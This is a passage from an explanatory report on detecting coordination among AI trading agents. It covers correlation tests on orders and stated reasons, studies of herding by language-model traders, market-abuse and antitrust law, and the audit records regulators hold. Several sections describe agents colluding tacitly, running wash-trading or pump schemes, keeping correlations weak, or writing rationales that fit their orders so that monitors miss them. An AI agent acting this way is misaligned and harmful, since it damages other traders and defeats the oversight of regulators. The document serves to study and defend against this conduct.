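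Once the asset's value is known, an investigator could work out how strongly each agent traded on it, but to interpret the result they would also need to know how many informed traders were competing. With the same price impact, three competing traders would each order 0.53 times the value, the same as each member of a two-agent cartel. The average price would distinguish the two cases, since it would reflect three quarters of the news with three competitors and half with the cartel. Measuring that difference through the noise would take many rounds of trading. Even then, only forcing an agent to deviate would show whether the agents were enforcing the arrangement.

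Xu and colleagues describe the reverse situation, in which each agent's behaviour looks competitive and only the correlation between agents changes. If two bidders in an auction each choose a random bid between 0 and 1, the winning bid, which is the highest, averages 2/3 when they choose independently but only 1/2 when they always choose the same number. The seller earns less, although each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases. In simulations, tests of a single bidder flagged coordinated bidding no more often than independent bidding, while tests of pairs detected the coordination every time once there was enough data. A monitor would have to check both order sizes and correlations, because order sizes alone would not reveal this scheme and correlations alone would not reveal the cartel in the Kyle market.

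### Adding the agents' reasons

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) treats monitoring agents' behaviour and monitoring their communication as separate types of check. Stated rationales offer a way to combine the two, because they may show whether agents that trade alike were responding to the same news. One possible test, which no one appears to have tried on trading agents, would work like this:

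1. Record each agent's reason before its order executes, and convert it into numbers for the direction, the strength of the view and the evidence cited.
2. Use an earlier period to learn how the agent's reasons translate into orders.
3. Predict each new order from its reason, and subtract the prediction from the actual order.
4. Test whether the unexplained parts correlate across agents, with a correction for the number of pairs.

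In the invented example below, the agents' reasons predict orders of 100 shares, but both agents deviate by 30 shares in the same direction at the same time.

| Interval | A, predicted | A, actual | B, predicted | B, actual | Unexplained part (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| 2 | −100 | −130 | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 | −100 | −130 | −30 |
| 4 | −100 | −70 | −100 | −70 | 30 |

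The actual orders have a correlation of only 0.08, so comparing order flows alone would probably miss the connection. The predicted orders have a correlation of 0, but the unexplained parts have a correlation of 1. If this pattern continued over hundreds of intervals, both agents would seem to be responding to something neither had mentioned.

The test would find nothing unexplained in the three-worlds example, because each agent's reason fully predicts its order. The correlation appears in the predicted orders instead. The next step would be to trace the agents' signals, which in that example leads to the person running both feeds.

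Xu and colleagues tested the most similar existing procedure. They gave 20 language models three different prompts each and had the resulting 60 agents bid in 200 auctions at each of several settings. They predicted the bids from the features of the orders being auctioned, rather than from the agents' reasons, and then compared the unexplained parts of the bids across agents. The average correlation between these parts was 0.053 for two agents running on the same model and 0.0001 for two agents running on different models.

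The agents had no way to communicate, so an unexplained correlation does not prove coordination. The result also depended on how well the researchers predicted the bids. When the prediction used only two of the six order features, the correlation for agents on the same model was 0.110. A test based on the agents' stated reasons would have the same weakness. If two agents both left a news story out of their rationales, their shared response to it would look like hidden coordination.

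The correlation is also small, at 0.053, and was detected only by averaging over 60 pairs. A test of one pair at the usual 5% significance level would need about 2,800 auctions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Deliberate coordination might produce a much stronger correlation, but careful agents could keep it weak.

Turning the reasons into numbers is another likely source of error. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* used a language model to label what the agents wrote. The labels were weak for an agent's decisions to scale down and its conclusions about its rival, both of which matter a great deal here. Agents might also learn to write reasons that fit whatever they ordered. The predictions would then look accurate, and no part of the orders would be left unexplained.

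A reviewer can check whether the news an agent cited was the real reason for its order by running the agent again without that news. If the order stays the same, the news was probably not the real reason. Few researchers keep the records this requires. Ren and colleagues looked for ten kinds of record in studies of trading agents, and the least common was the results of repeating a decision with identical inputs.

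When several agents have the same owner, a reviewer could also look for contradictory reasons, like those of agents A and C in the four-part pump scheme. A contradiction means little on its own, but it is more suspicious if the agents disagree about a fact, such as whether the company's profits beat the forecast, or if they disagree mainly when their orders can trade with each other. For instance, if two agents gave opposing reasons in 5% of all intervals but in 60% of those in which they traded with each other, the reviewer could reasonably ask the owner who had set up the two strategies. Some of that gap would arise even without coordination, because two agents can trade with each other only when one is buying and the other selling. It would be fairer to compare the 60% with the rate in intervals when the agents took opposite sides but traded with outsiders instead.

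## Agents that trade alike without coordinating

Two agents' orders may move together because the agents are following a shared plan or because they have a common signal, such as the same news, data, prompt or underlying model. A common signal can make their orders correlated even if neither agent knows that the other exists.

### Removing a common signal

Suppose each order from agents A and B is the sum of two parts. One part depends on a news feed that both agents read, and the other on research that only that agent has done. Each part accounts for half the variance of the agent's orders.

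| Interval | Response to the feed (both) | A's own part | B's own part | A's order | B's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −100 | 100 | −100 | 0 | −200 |
| 4 | −100 | −100 | 100 | −200 | 0 |

The average product of the two agents' orders is 10,000, and the variance of each agent's orders is 20,000. The correlation is therefore 0.5, although A and B have not coordinated. Comparing the variance of a group's total order flow with the sum of its members' separate variances has the same weakness. The ratio would be 1 for unrelated agents, but it is 10.5 for 20 agents like A and B.

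An investigator who has the feed can estimate how strongly each agent responds to it and subtract that response from each of its orders. What remains of the orders is uncorrelated across agents.

Correcting for a shared signal is harder when the investigator can't see it directly. A score for the mood of the news might capture 80% of the variation in what the agents responded to, and subtracting the response to that score would leave a correlation of 0.17. With a week of data from a thousand accounts, the threshold calculated earlier was about 0.12, so the test would usually flag this honest pair. If the investigator doesn't know about the feed, the full correlation of 0.5 remains.

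Subtracting a signal can also hide a scheme. In the earlier same-side world, one person ran both agents' feeds and sent them identical signals. Subtracting the feed would bring the correlation to zero and make that scheme look like two honest agents reading the news. Subtracting prices can also hide a scheme, since the planning agents that created a bubble together reacted when the price crossed certain levels. An investigator needs to know who produces a signal and who receives it before subtracting it, because a news agency's headline with thousands of readers is a more innocent explanation than a feed with two subscribers.

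### Models that ignored the crowd

Economists often use "herding" in a narrower sense than trading alike. Hansen and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, define it in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* as disregarding one's own information to follow the market. They tested language models in an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals.

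In one version, an asset is worth 50, with a 15% chance that news changes its value to 0 or 100. If there is news, most traders receive a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They also see the price and the earlier trades. Each trader chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing if the signal is good, and chooses separately for a bad signal.

The four models (Llama 3, Nova Pro and two versions of Claude) followed their own signals in 97% of decisions on average, compared with 51% for the professionals. The professionals herded in about 6% of decisions and the models never did. In a second version of the experiment, where everyone knew there was news, the models followed their signals 61% of the time and the professionals 46%, and again no model herded.

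Some of this independence was a mistake. In one session, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, which took the price to 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if the earlier trades contained no information. With those trades taken into account, the values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to make the most profitable decision, the models herded in 47% of decisions. A firm that deploys trading agents would probably want the same from them, so the result without guidance may be a poor guide to how its agents would trade.

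The experiment also gave traders separate signals. Two traders who follow their own 70%-accurate signals choose the same side 58% of the time, a correlation of 0.16. If both followed the same signal, they would always choose the same side, though neither would be herding in the narrow sense. Hansen and Lee mention that this is called "spurious herding". Agents that herd less than people could therefore still trade more alike than people do if they get their information from the same source.

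### Models that read the same news

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested how several models trade on the same information. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 300 shares and an unsourced report that the company was under investigation over its accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

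Without the report, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought after a fall. Their correlation on a quiet day would therefore poorly predict how similarly they trade after bad news.

Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents with these habits into a simulated market. With 400 agents, the fake headline crashed the price in every run because their sell orders all arrived within about four minutes. This might look like an organised attack to a surveillance system. Yet every agent could truthfully cite the headline as its reason for selling, and the headline's writer might be the only one who planned anything.

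Other studies that Wang and Saxena summarise find similar behaviour. In a comparison of more than 350 language models, when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Eight models' stock-price predictions moved together, and shared prompts concentrated agents' actions in a trading stress test. Ten forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68 if every pair was equally correlated. Much of this evidence concerns answers and forecasts, but agents with the same forecast may still place different orders because they hold different positions.

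*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compares the trading decisions of seven models in the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between the price and the asset's value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. To try to remove a common signal from the decisions, the researchers estimated how each model responded to the price gap and subtracted that response. What remained was still correlated across models, more strongly for more capable ones. Coming from the same provider made no clear difference.

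Ross and colleagues report that the remaining part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and that averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. This implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5, as in the example with agents A and B. But the models also had the same information about trends, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers did not remove the effects of this information, so ordinary reactions to it could explain some of the correlation. The link with capability is also less certain than it looks, because the 21 pairs in the analysis came from only seven models.

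Ross and colleagues found that adding more language-model traders to a simulated market brought the price closer to the asset's true value, so trading alike was not always harmful. But when every agent also read eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

Evidence from real portfolios is much less direct. Meng and Chen's *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the quarterly holdings of 10,957 American investment managers from 2013 to 2024. In their model, each AI-driven investor's signal contains an error shared by all such investors and an error specific to that investor. They estimate a weight of 0.60 on the shared error, which implies a correlation of 0.36 between two investors' errors if the shared and specific errors have equal variance. But quarterly holdings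 do not show individual orders or which software chose them, and most of the data predate language-model trading agents.

### The effect of the prompt

Agents that run on the same model can trade very differently. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated stock market where a short instruction could turn a language model into a value investor, a momentum trader or a contrarian. The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money. In one test, two ordinary investors, two optimists and two market makers traded for 15 rounds. The share was worth $28 but started at $56. Across the simulations, whether a bubble formed depended on the mix of traders.

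Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models may respond alike to the same prompts or market conditions. In the simulations, however, copies of one model could take opposite sides of a trade when given different prompts. Knowing that two accounts use the same model is therefore not enough to predict how closely their trades will correlate.

Ouyang and Sui filled each of their single-model markets with 20 copies of one model that had the same instructions, cash and shares. The copies still made different forecasts, and trading volume was higher when their forecasts differed more. But giving every agent instructions that suppressed particular biases made bubbles smaller, and giving them instructions that amplified those biases made bubbles larger. A popular prompt template could have similar effects on a market even if the customers using it have never heard of one another.

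### Isolated agents that bought the same shares

In the experiment closest to real trading, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents simulated accounts of $100,000 each and let them trade at live prices for seven days in October 2026. The study, *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, used four models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had five groups of ten agents. One group was isolated, while members of the other four could read each other's posts or notes.

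All 50 Opus agents bought the semiconductor stock TSM, including the ten in isolation, and 46 of them did so on the first day. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second. On one Opus message board, nine of the ten agents wrote down the same warning level for the bond market, a spread of 3.5%, although no post on that board had mentioned it. An investigator who found nine accounts using the same threshold could easily mistake the match for an agreed plan.

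Fayaz and colleagues also counted how often agents traded in step, meaning that another member of the group traded the same stock in the same direction within 30 minutes. They left out SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market. The ranges below cover the four models.

| | Isolated groups | Groups that could communicate |
|---|---|---|
| All trades in step | 36–57% | 50–88% |
| Sales in step | 14–53% | 40–91% |

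The isolated groups provide what Fayaz and colleagues call a no-peer baseline. If half of an isolated group's trades match, the same share in another group is no evidence of communication, and only matches above that share need another explanation. Unlike subtracting signals one by one, this method accounts for shared news and habits that nobody has thought to measure, because the isolated copies have them too. It still fails if the shared feed contains the plan, since the isolated copies would also receive it.

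The excess in this experiment suggests that communication made the agents' trading more alike, especially their selling. But the experiment had only one group for each combination of model and communication method, so some differences may come from a group's particular history.

A second comparison used the order in which agents started work each morning. Some started late enough to see another member's new post, while others started at almost the same time as that member and could not. Seeing the post made an agent about 7 percentage points more likely to reuse an eight-word phrase from it but had no detectable effect on that morning's trades. Even agents that could not see each other's new posts shared a new phrase in 14% of cases, often because they had received the same research. Similar wording in two agents' stated rationales is therefore weak evidence that either influenced the other's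 orders.

### Why the results differ

Ren and colleagues conclude that the evidence on herding is mixed. They contrast the Federal Reserve experiments with a study in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating they were shown, even a fake one. Differences in what the agents shared and what the researchers in each study compared them with explain much of the disagreement.

| Experiment | What the agents shared | Comparison | Result |
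|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Instructions and trading history, but not private signals | Financial professionals | Less herding |
| Wang and Saxena | A headline | The same models without it | Much more selling |
| Ross and colleagues | Every market scenario | Models with independent errors | Correlated decisions |
| Fayaz and colleagues | Model, instructions, tools and live news | Isolated groups | Many trades in step even in isolation |

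These experiments suggest that language models tend to act on the information they have, so they trade independently when that information differs and alike when it is the same. How an agent learns also matters. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations for the European Central Bank in which Q-learning agents coordinated closely and were prone to extreme behaviour resembling a bank run. Language models were less prone to such runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

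The Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are preparing a more direct test, *Project Logos* (2026), which they launched in June. They will compare language models with rule-based portfolio managers in the same simulated market and look for conditions that make decisions more or less correlated. They plan to produce a working prototype and a report.

### The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure

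The economists Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny devised a common measure of herding for investment funds. For one stock in one period, it is

herding = |buyers / (buyers + sellers) − *p*| − chance adjustment

Here *p* is the share of purchases among the investors' trades in all stocks during that period. Subtracting it removes any general tendency to buy or sell. The chance adjustment is the average gap that would arise if each investor independently bought with probability *p*. Researchers usually average the result over many stocks and periods.

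Suppose 20 agents trade a share, 15 buying and 5 selling, while *p* is 50%. The proportion buying is 75%, so the gap is 0.25. Twenty independent coin tosses would produce an average gap of 0.088, and subtracting that gives a measure of 0.162.

This shows that buyers were unusually concentrated in one stock, but not why. Twenty agents like A and B, each with half its order variance from a common signal, would average about 0.17 if both parts of their orders were normally distributed. Even without coordinating, they would score slightly higher than the agents in the example.

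The measure also misses some schemes. If 20 accounts wash trade and ten finish the period as buyers and ten as sellers, it gives −0.088, which looks like less herding than chance would produce. It counts traders rather than shares, so a cartel whose members all buy a little less scores the same as competitors. Similar trading can also shift *p* itself and so go undetected. The agents in Fayaz and colleagues' study started with cash, so nearly all their first trades must have been purchases. With *p* close to 100%, even a stock that everyone bought would score near zero.

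Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied the measure to live trading by AI agents. The measure could help a regulator see whether agents are crowding into the same stocks, but it cannot identify which accounts coordinated.

### What a flag justifies

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when coordination is rare. A group of 450 accounts contains about 100,000 pairs. Suppose 10 of those pairs coordinate, and a test catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 10 coordinating pairs and about 100 others.

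| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating | 10 | 9.9 |
| Not coordinating | 99,990 | 100.0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 109.9 |

Only 9.9 of the 109.9 flags are correct, or about 9%, and the rest fall on innocent pairs. The test is still useful, because a flag raises the chance that a pair is coordinating from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11.

Honest agents that trade on the same signals add to the false alarms. If 1% of the honest pairs use the same model and prompt, and the test flags half of those pairs, there are about 500 more false alarms, and the share of correct flags falls to 1.6%.

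A second test with the same accuracy would raise the 9% to about 99% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Another correlation test on the same orders would not be independent, since the headline that caused a false positive in the first test could easily cause one in the second. The investigator needs a different kind of evidence, such as a common owner, money moving between the accounts or messages that arrange the trades.

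A flag therefore justifies opening an inquiry, but not punishing anyone or closing an account. The investigator can start by preserving the records, finding out which models, prompts and feeds the agents used, and checking who controls the agents. If the agents are available, the investigator can also run them again without the suspected signal, or run isolated copies, to see how much of the similarity remains. A shared news feed with many subscribers might quickly explain the similarity, while a private feed run by the accounts' owner would be a reason to continue the inquiry. The absence of a flag does not clear anyone, because a group that coordinates deliberately can weaken all of the signs that would raise one.

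## What the law requires and who can see across agents

An investigator who follows up a flag must eventually prove that someone broke a particular rule. The test is mainly the trade's effect under EU market abuse law, its purpose under American securities law, and whether the traders had an agreement with each other under antitrust law. The same trading can therefore break one of these laws and comply with another.

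### What an investigator has to prove

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation has applied since 2016, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Under Article 12(1)(a), a trade or order is manipulation if it is likely to mislead others about supply, demand or price, or to hold the price at an artificial level. The text does not mention intent. A trader's only defence is to show both a legitimate reason and compliance with one of the few "accepted market practices" that national regulators have approved.

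Under Article 12, spreading false information counts as manipulation only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. The article also covers people who give opinions on a share they secretly hold and then profit from the effect, and "persons acting in collaboration" who gain a dominant position over supply or demand and so fix prices. A separate directive requires criminal penalties for serious, intentional manipulation.

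In the United States, Section 9(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers similar conduct, but only if the trader had a prohibited purpose. It bans making a trade that leaves the real owner unchanged in order to create a false appearance of active trading, and making a series of trades that moves a price in order to get other people to buy or sell. The SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, requires intent to deceive, although most courts also accept extreme recklessness. For futures, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) must show that a wash trader meant to avoid a genuine market position.

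A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. The Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel conduct does not by itself prove an agreement, and in 2007 that a lawsuit alleging only parallel conduct cannot proceed. Plaintiffs therefore look for more evidence, such as secret meetings or conduct that makes sense only if rivals had agreed. EU competition law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement, but these still require direct or indirect contact between the firms.

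| Scheme | EU market abuse law | US securities law | Antitrust law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash trading | A misleading signal | No change of owner, and the purpose of faking activity | Rarely relevant |
| Pump scheme | A misleading signal, an artificial price or a hidden interest | Trades that move the price, and the purpose of drawing others in | An agreement, if independent traders take part |
| Tacit collusion | A misleading signal, an artificial price or collaboration | Deception, with intent or recklessness | An agreement |

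### One owner with several agents

The three-account ring is the easiest case. Software is not a legal person, so a court would probably treat the agents as tools the owner used to trade. An EU regulator could show that the trades gave a false picture of demand, and the regulation's annex lists trades that leave the real owner unchanged as one sign of manipulation. The agents' sincere reasons would be a poor defence.

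An American investigator would also have to prove the owner's purpose. The agents' reasons are little evidence of that. Stronger evidence might include the owner's choice of three strategies that trigger one another, the instructions to the agents, the source of the accounts' money or a payment for producing volume. In the NexFundAI cases, employees explained the purpose to people working for the FBI. Using an agent that has no information about the plan does not protect the owner, because federal criminal law treats a person who wilfully causes an illegal act as if they had committed it.

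Antitrust law adds nothing here, because a conspiracy needs at least two independent parties. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that even a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other.

The pump scheme divided into four parts is a slightly harder case. Agent B's post truthfully says that the share is rising, so the EU rule on false information may not apply. But the owner bought to push up the price and used B to attract buyers while holding an undisclosed position. The regulator could rely on the artificial price, or on the rule about hidden interests if B's post also gave an opinion. In the United States, the rule on price-moving trades covers someone acting alone, so dividing the work among agents would not help the owner.

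### Two firms whose agents learned to collude

Suppose instead that A and B belong to rival firms and have each learned to buy 150 shares when each would buy 200 if they were competing. The firms have had no contact, so a Sherman Act claim would almost certainly fail. American securities law fits the case no better, because every order is genuine, nobody has lied, and neither agent is trying to get anyone else to trade.

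An EU regulator could argue that the price is artificial because it reflects half the news instead of two thirds. However, a single informed trader with no rivals would place an order as large as the cartel's combined order and produce the same price, and few people would call that trader a manipulator. It is also unclear whether agents that adapted to each other through prices count as "persons acting in collaboration". No court appears to have decided the question.

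The planning agents that created a bubble are more legally exposed. They bought above the asset's true value and sold to the followers they had attracted. Article 12 specifically mentions orders that start or strengthen a trend and so mislead others. An American regulator would again need to show purpose, and a firm could reply that it had only told its agent to maximise profit. That reply would be much weaker if the firm had seen the pattern in its own tests and deployed the agent anyway.

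A shared supplier can change the legal analysis. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors coordinate through a common supplier or customer instead of dealing with each other directly. An earlier version of the study by Dou and colleagues describes collusion through shared learning bias in these terms. The comparison goes too far legally, because American courts generally also want evidence that the competitors agreed with one another. Over-pruning can also occur without a shared supplier, as long as the algorithms make the same mistake.

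EU courts have accepted fairly thin evidence of contact. In *Eturas* (2016), an online booking system told travel agencies that it was capping their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that agencies that knew of the message and did not object could be presumed to have colluded. If a supplier told its clients that its trading agents avoid competing with each other, those clients might be in a similar position.

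### Agents that each followed an innocent instruction

In the earlier example, one agent had to buy 300 shares before noon and another agent with the same owner had to sell 300. If the owner wrote both instructions to fake volume, this is ordinary wash trading. But two managers at one firm might have given the instructions independently, or a software planner might have written them after a person asked it only to raise profits.

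An American regulator would then struggle to prove purpose, though the firm could still be at fault for its controls. FINRA's Rule 5210 generally treats accidental trades between two parts of a firm as genuine, but it requires the firm to have procedures to review for and prevent a pattern of such trades between related algorithms. It is one of the few rules that require a comparison across agents, and FINRA can enforce it without showing that anyone wanted to manipulate the market.

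In the EU, the effect of the trades might be enough for a breach of Article 12. The EU's main law on investment services also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that stop their systems from being used for market abuse. If a software planner devised the scheme, these duties would be easier to apply than a test of intent, because the regulator would not have to find a person who had thought of the scheme. In either system, an owner who keeps the same agents running after a broker points out the pattern can hardly claim not to know about it.

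If two agents with unrelated owners both trade on a fake headline, neither owner has manipulated the market. The person to pursue is whoever planted the headline.

### Who holds which records

Applying any of these tests depends on connecting the accounts, and each institution can connect only some of them.

| Holder | What it normally has | What it can link |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Its own orders, and its agents' instructions and reasons if it keeps them | Its own agents |
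| Broker | Its customers' identities and orders | Accounts at that broker |
| Exchange | All orders on its own market | Accounts or member firms on that market |
| US regulators | Orders and trades in shares and options from all brokers and exchanges | Accounts with the same customer code |
| EU regulators | Reports of completed trades, and order records on request | Trades by the same client on several markets |
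| Anyone, for a public blockchain | Settled trades and payments between wallets | Wallets that trade with or pay each other |

The American system is called the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges have until the next morning to report each step of an order, from arrival to cancellation or execution. The system gives each customer a code, derived from their tax number, that is the same at every broker. In February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting most individual customers' names, addresses and birth years. An investigator can still see that two accounts share a code, but has to ask a broker who the customer is.

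If one person opened accounts A, B and C at three brokers, each broker would see a customer who bought 100 shares and sold 100. The customer code would connect the three accounts, and the investigator could then see from the trades that they formed a ring, without needing a correlation test.

EU investment firms report completed trades to their national regulator by the end of the next working day. Each report identifies the buyer and seller, using a standard code for a company and usually a national identifier for a person. These reports leave out unfilled orders, which matter in a scheme like Joseph Taub's. When one of his helper accounts offered 2,500 shares and sold 100, an EU transaction report would have shown only the 100. The exchange must keep the full order records for five years, but the regulator has to request them. A 2024 amendment to the Market Abuse Regulation requires regulators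 of markets with a lot of cross-border trading to share order data.

EU reports also include a code for the algorithm if a firm's own algorithm made the investment decision or executed the trade. That sounds ideal for comparing agents, but it has two large gaps:

- Each firm chooses its own codes. Two firms that use the same model will report unrelated codes, and neither code shows whether the algorithm is a fixed rule, a Q-learning table or a language model.
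- The investment-decision code covers decisions made inside the reporting firm. If a customer connects their own agent to a broker, the broker reports the customer's trade without identifying the agent.

Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders rely on which algorithms, so they study collusion in simulations. Regulators have more data, but they would also have trouble picking out all the trades made by one kind of agent.

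### Where the identities break down

A customer code connects accounts only if they are in the same person's name. Friends who trade in a circle have different codes, and so do companies with a common owner. A foreign broker may also combine many customers in one account with an American broker, in which case the American broker may see only the foreign broker's identity. Comparing order flows is most useful in these cases, since the accounts' behaviour may still connect them.

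The Consolidated Audit Trail covers shares and options but not futures. On its futures exchanges, CME Group requires an identifier for whoever operates a trading system, and the CFTC collects information on who owns and controls large accounts. So if one agent pushed up share prices while another profited from share-index futures, an investigator would have to combine two sets of records that use different identifiers.

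Crypto wallets have no names, and one person can create thousands of them. An exchange that verifies its customers can connect their accounts, but only the ones on that exchange. The EU's law on crypto-assets bans manipulation in terms similar to Article 12 and requires trading platforms to report suspicious activity. The US Congress had not passed comparable crypto legislation before the November 2026 elections, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

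Agents make identification harder because investigators can no longer tell what placed an order by knowing who owns the account. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. A customer could run ten agents through one account, or use one agent to manage accounts at ten brokers, and investigators couldn't see either arrangement from the customer code.

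### Why the records leave out the reasons

Audit trails and transaction reports have standard fields for who traded, what, when and at what price, but normally none for why. Ren and colleagues explain that this was adequate for conventional algorithms because the logic was written down and a firm could inspect it. A tested version would also respond the same way to the same inputs. A language-model agent may respond differently, and its developer may have changed the model since the trade.

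An agent's stated reasons usually stay with whoever runs the agent. A professional trader's firm would have them, while an ordinary investor's may be in a log on their own computer or at the company that provides the model. A broker that runs agents for its customers, as Robinhood does, may have both the reasons and the orders, which would make it unusually well placed to compare them. The model's developer might see similar instructions from customers of several brokers, but would not necessarily know which orders went through.

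The regulator can therefore compare orders across firms but can't see the agents' reasons, and each firm sees only its own agents' orders and reasons. The test suggested earlier needs both the orders and the reasons, because it looks for correlations that the reasons do not explain. A regulator could demand the reasons after opening an inquiry, if the firm had kept a record of them. Requiring firms to keep these records would probably be more useful than sending them all to a central database, which would be expensive and would expose firms' strategies.

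Even complete records may not show where a scheme began. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed multi-agent tasks in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. These were not trading tasks, and none involved a planner deliberately hiding its role.

### What regulators were saying in late 2026

The Bank of England has given the problem more public attention than most authorities. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech that trading agents might collude without being detected. He also said that heads of trading would be held responsible (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). If that changed, the Bank would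 tend to raise concerns with firms first, then with regulators. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in November that Hall was again warning of collusion, along with greater volatility and threats to liquidity.

Deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that requiring a person to approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a crash, and suggested building public policy goals into agents' objectives. A market-wide switch could contain a crash like the one caused by the fake headline, but it would do little about two agents that quietly trade too little.

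The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and their interactions. Business Quarter reports that the committee still considers agents to be in limited use in the most important financial functions. In a survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms that answered in full used agents that could act within defined limits, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so the share of firms with autonomous trading agents may be smaller.

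American regulators were at an earlier stage. The CFTC scheduled a public forum for 28 October, with one session on agents that carry out transactions for market participants and the requirements that might apply to them. The CFTC announced no decision in the agenda, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). Its chairman, Michael Selig, has said that the agency is building its own AI tools to police markets. Davis's *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (2026) reported in December that other regulators already use AI to monitor exposures and communications. Monitoring communications will help detect agents that coordinate by writing to each other, but not those that coordinate through prices.

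Ren and colleagues summarise two other documents that are easy to misread. Under a briefing on algorithmic trading from ESMA, the EU's markets authority, a firm is fully responsible for algorithms it gets from someone else, and expectations about governance and explanation extend to AI. A firm therefore cannot blame its model's developer, but the responsibility still attaches to one firm's system. In April 2026, American banking regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on model risk, which had called for independent checks of a model's design and results. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. A bank's agents are still subject to the laws on manipulation, but banks now have less official advice on how to test them.

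### Should collusion without agreement be unlawful?

Goldstein argues that regulators look for communication or intent because people find it hard to sustain collusion without them. Learning algorithms can sustain it without either, at least in simulations, and the damage to prices and liquidity is similar whether or not anyone intended it. Goldstein therefore thinks regulators may need to change their approach. He considers the case for change even stronger for agents that manipulate prices together, because they also make markets less stable. He does not propose a specific rule.

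The best-known argument for keeping the legal requirement of an agreement comes from the American legal scholar Donald Turner, who pointed out in 1962 that a firm with few rivals cannot sensibly ignore how they will react to its prices. A court can forbid meetings and agreements, but a firm could hardly obey an order to stop thinking about its rivals. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that firms choose to collude tacitly and that penalties could deter them.

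Turner's objection is weaker for software, because a court could order a firm to remove past prices from its agent's memory and then verify that the firm had complied. The remedy might still fail, because a shorter memory could worsen over-pruning.

Firms would also find it hard to know whether they were complying. In Lee's pricing experiments, Claude and Gemini earned nearly as much as a cartel when they shared a market, while Claude and GPT earned roughly competitive profits. A firm using Claude could therefore break or obey a law against collusive outcomes depending on which model its competitor chose. A regulator would have similar trouble in a live market, where nobody knows the exact competitive benchmark. Aaron Brown's objection that caution is normal in markets is strongest here.

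Dou and colleagues discuss a narrower proposal from the economist Joseph Harrington, which would define collusion in law as high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing deviation, whether or not they agreed to do so. This would cover the Q-learning traders in low-noise markets but not those that held back because of bad luck in training. Investigators could look for punishment by forcing one agent to deviate, as Tran and Yu did.

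But that definition does not match the harm very closely. Two of Tran and Yu's pricing agents charged almost the same high price, so customers would lose about as much from either one. Only one would break the law, because it matched a rival's price cuts. A court would also need to distinguish punishment from an ordinary competitive response, and Tran and Yu needed a complete model of the market to do that.

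American courts have been reluctant to go this far. In 1984 a federal appeals court refused to let the Federal Trade Commission ban pricing practices that four makers of petrol additives had adopted separately. The court required evidence that the companies had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked a legitimate business reason. A California law on shared pricing algorithms, in force since January 2026, makes lawsuits easier to bring but still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

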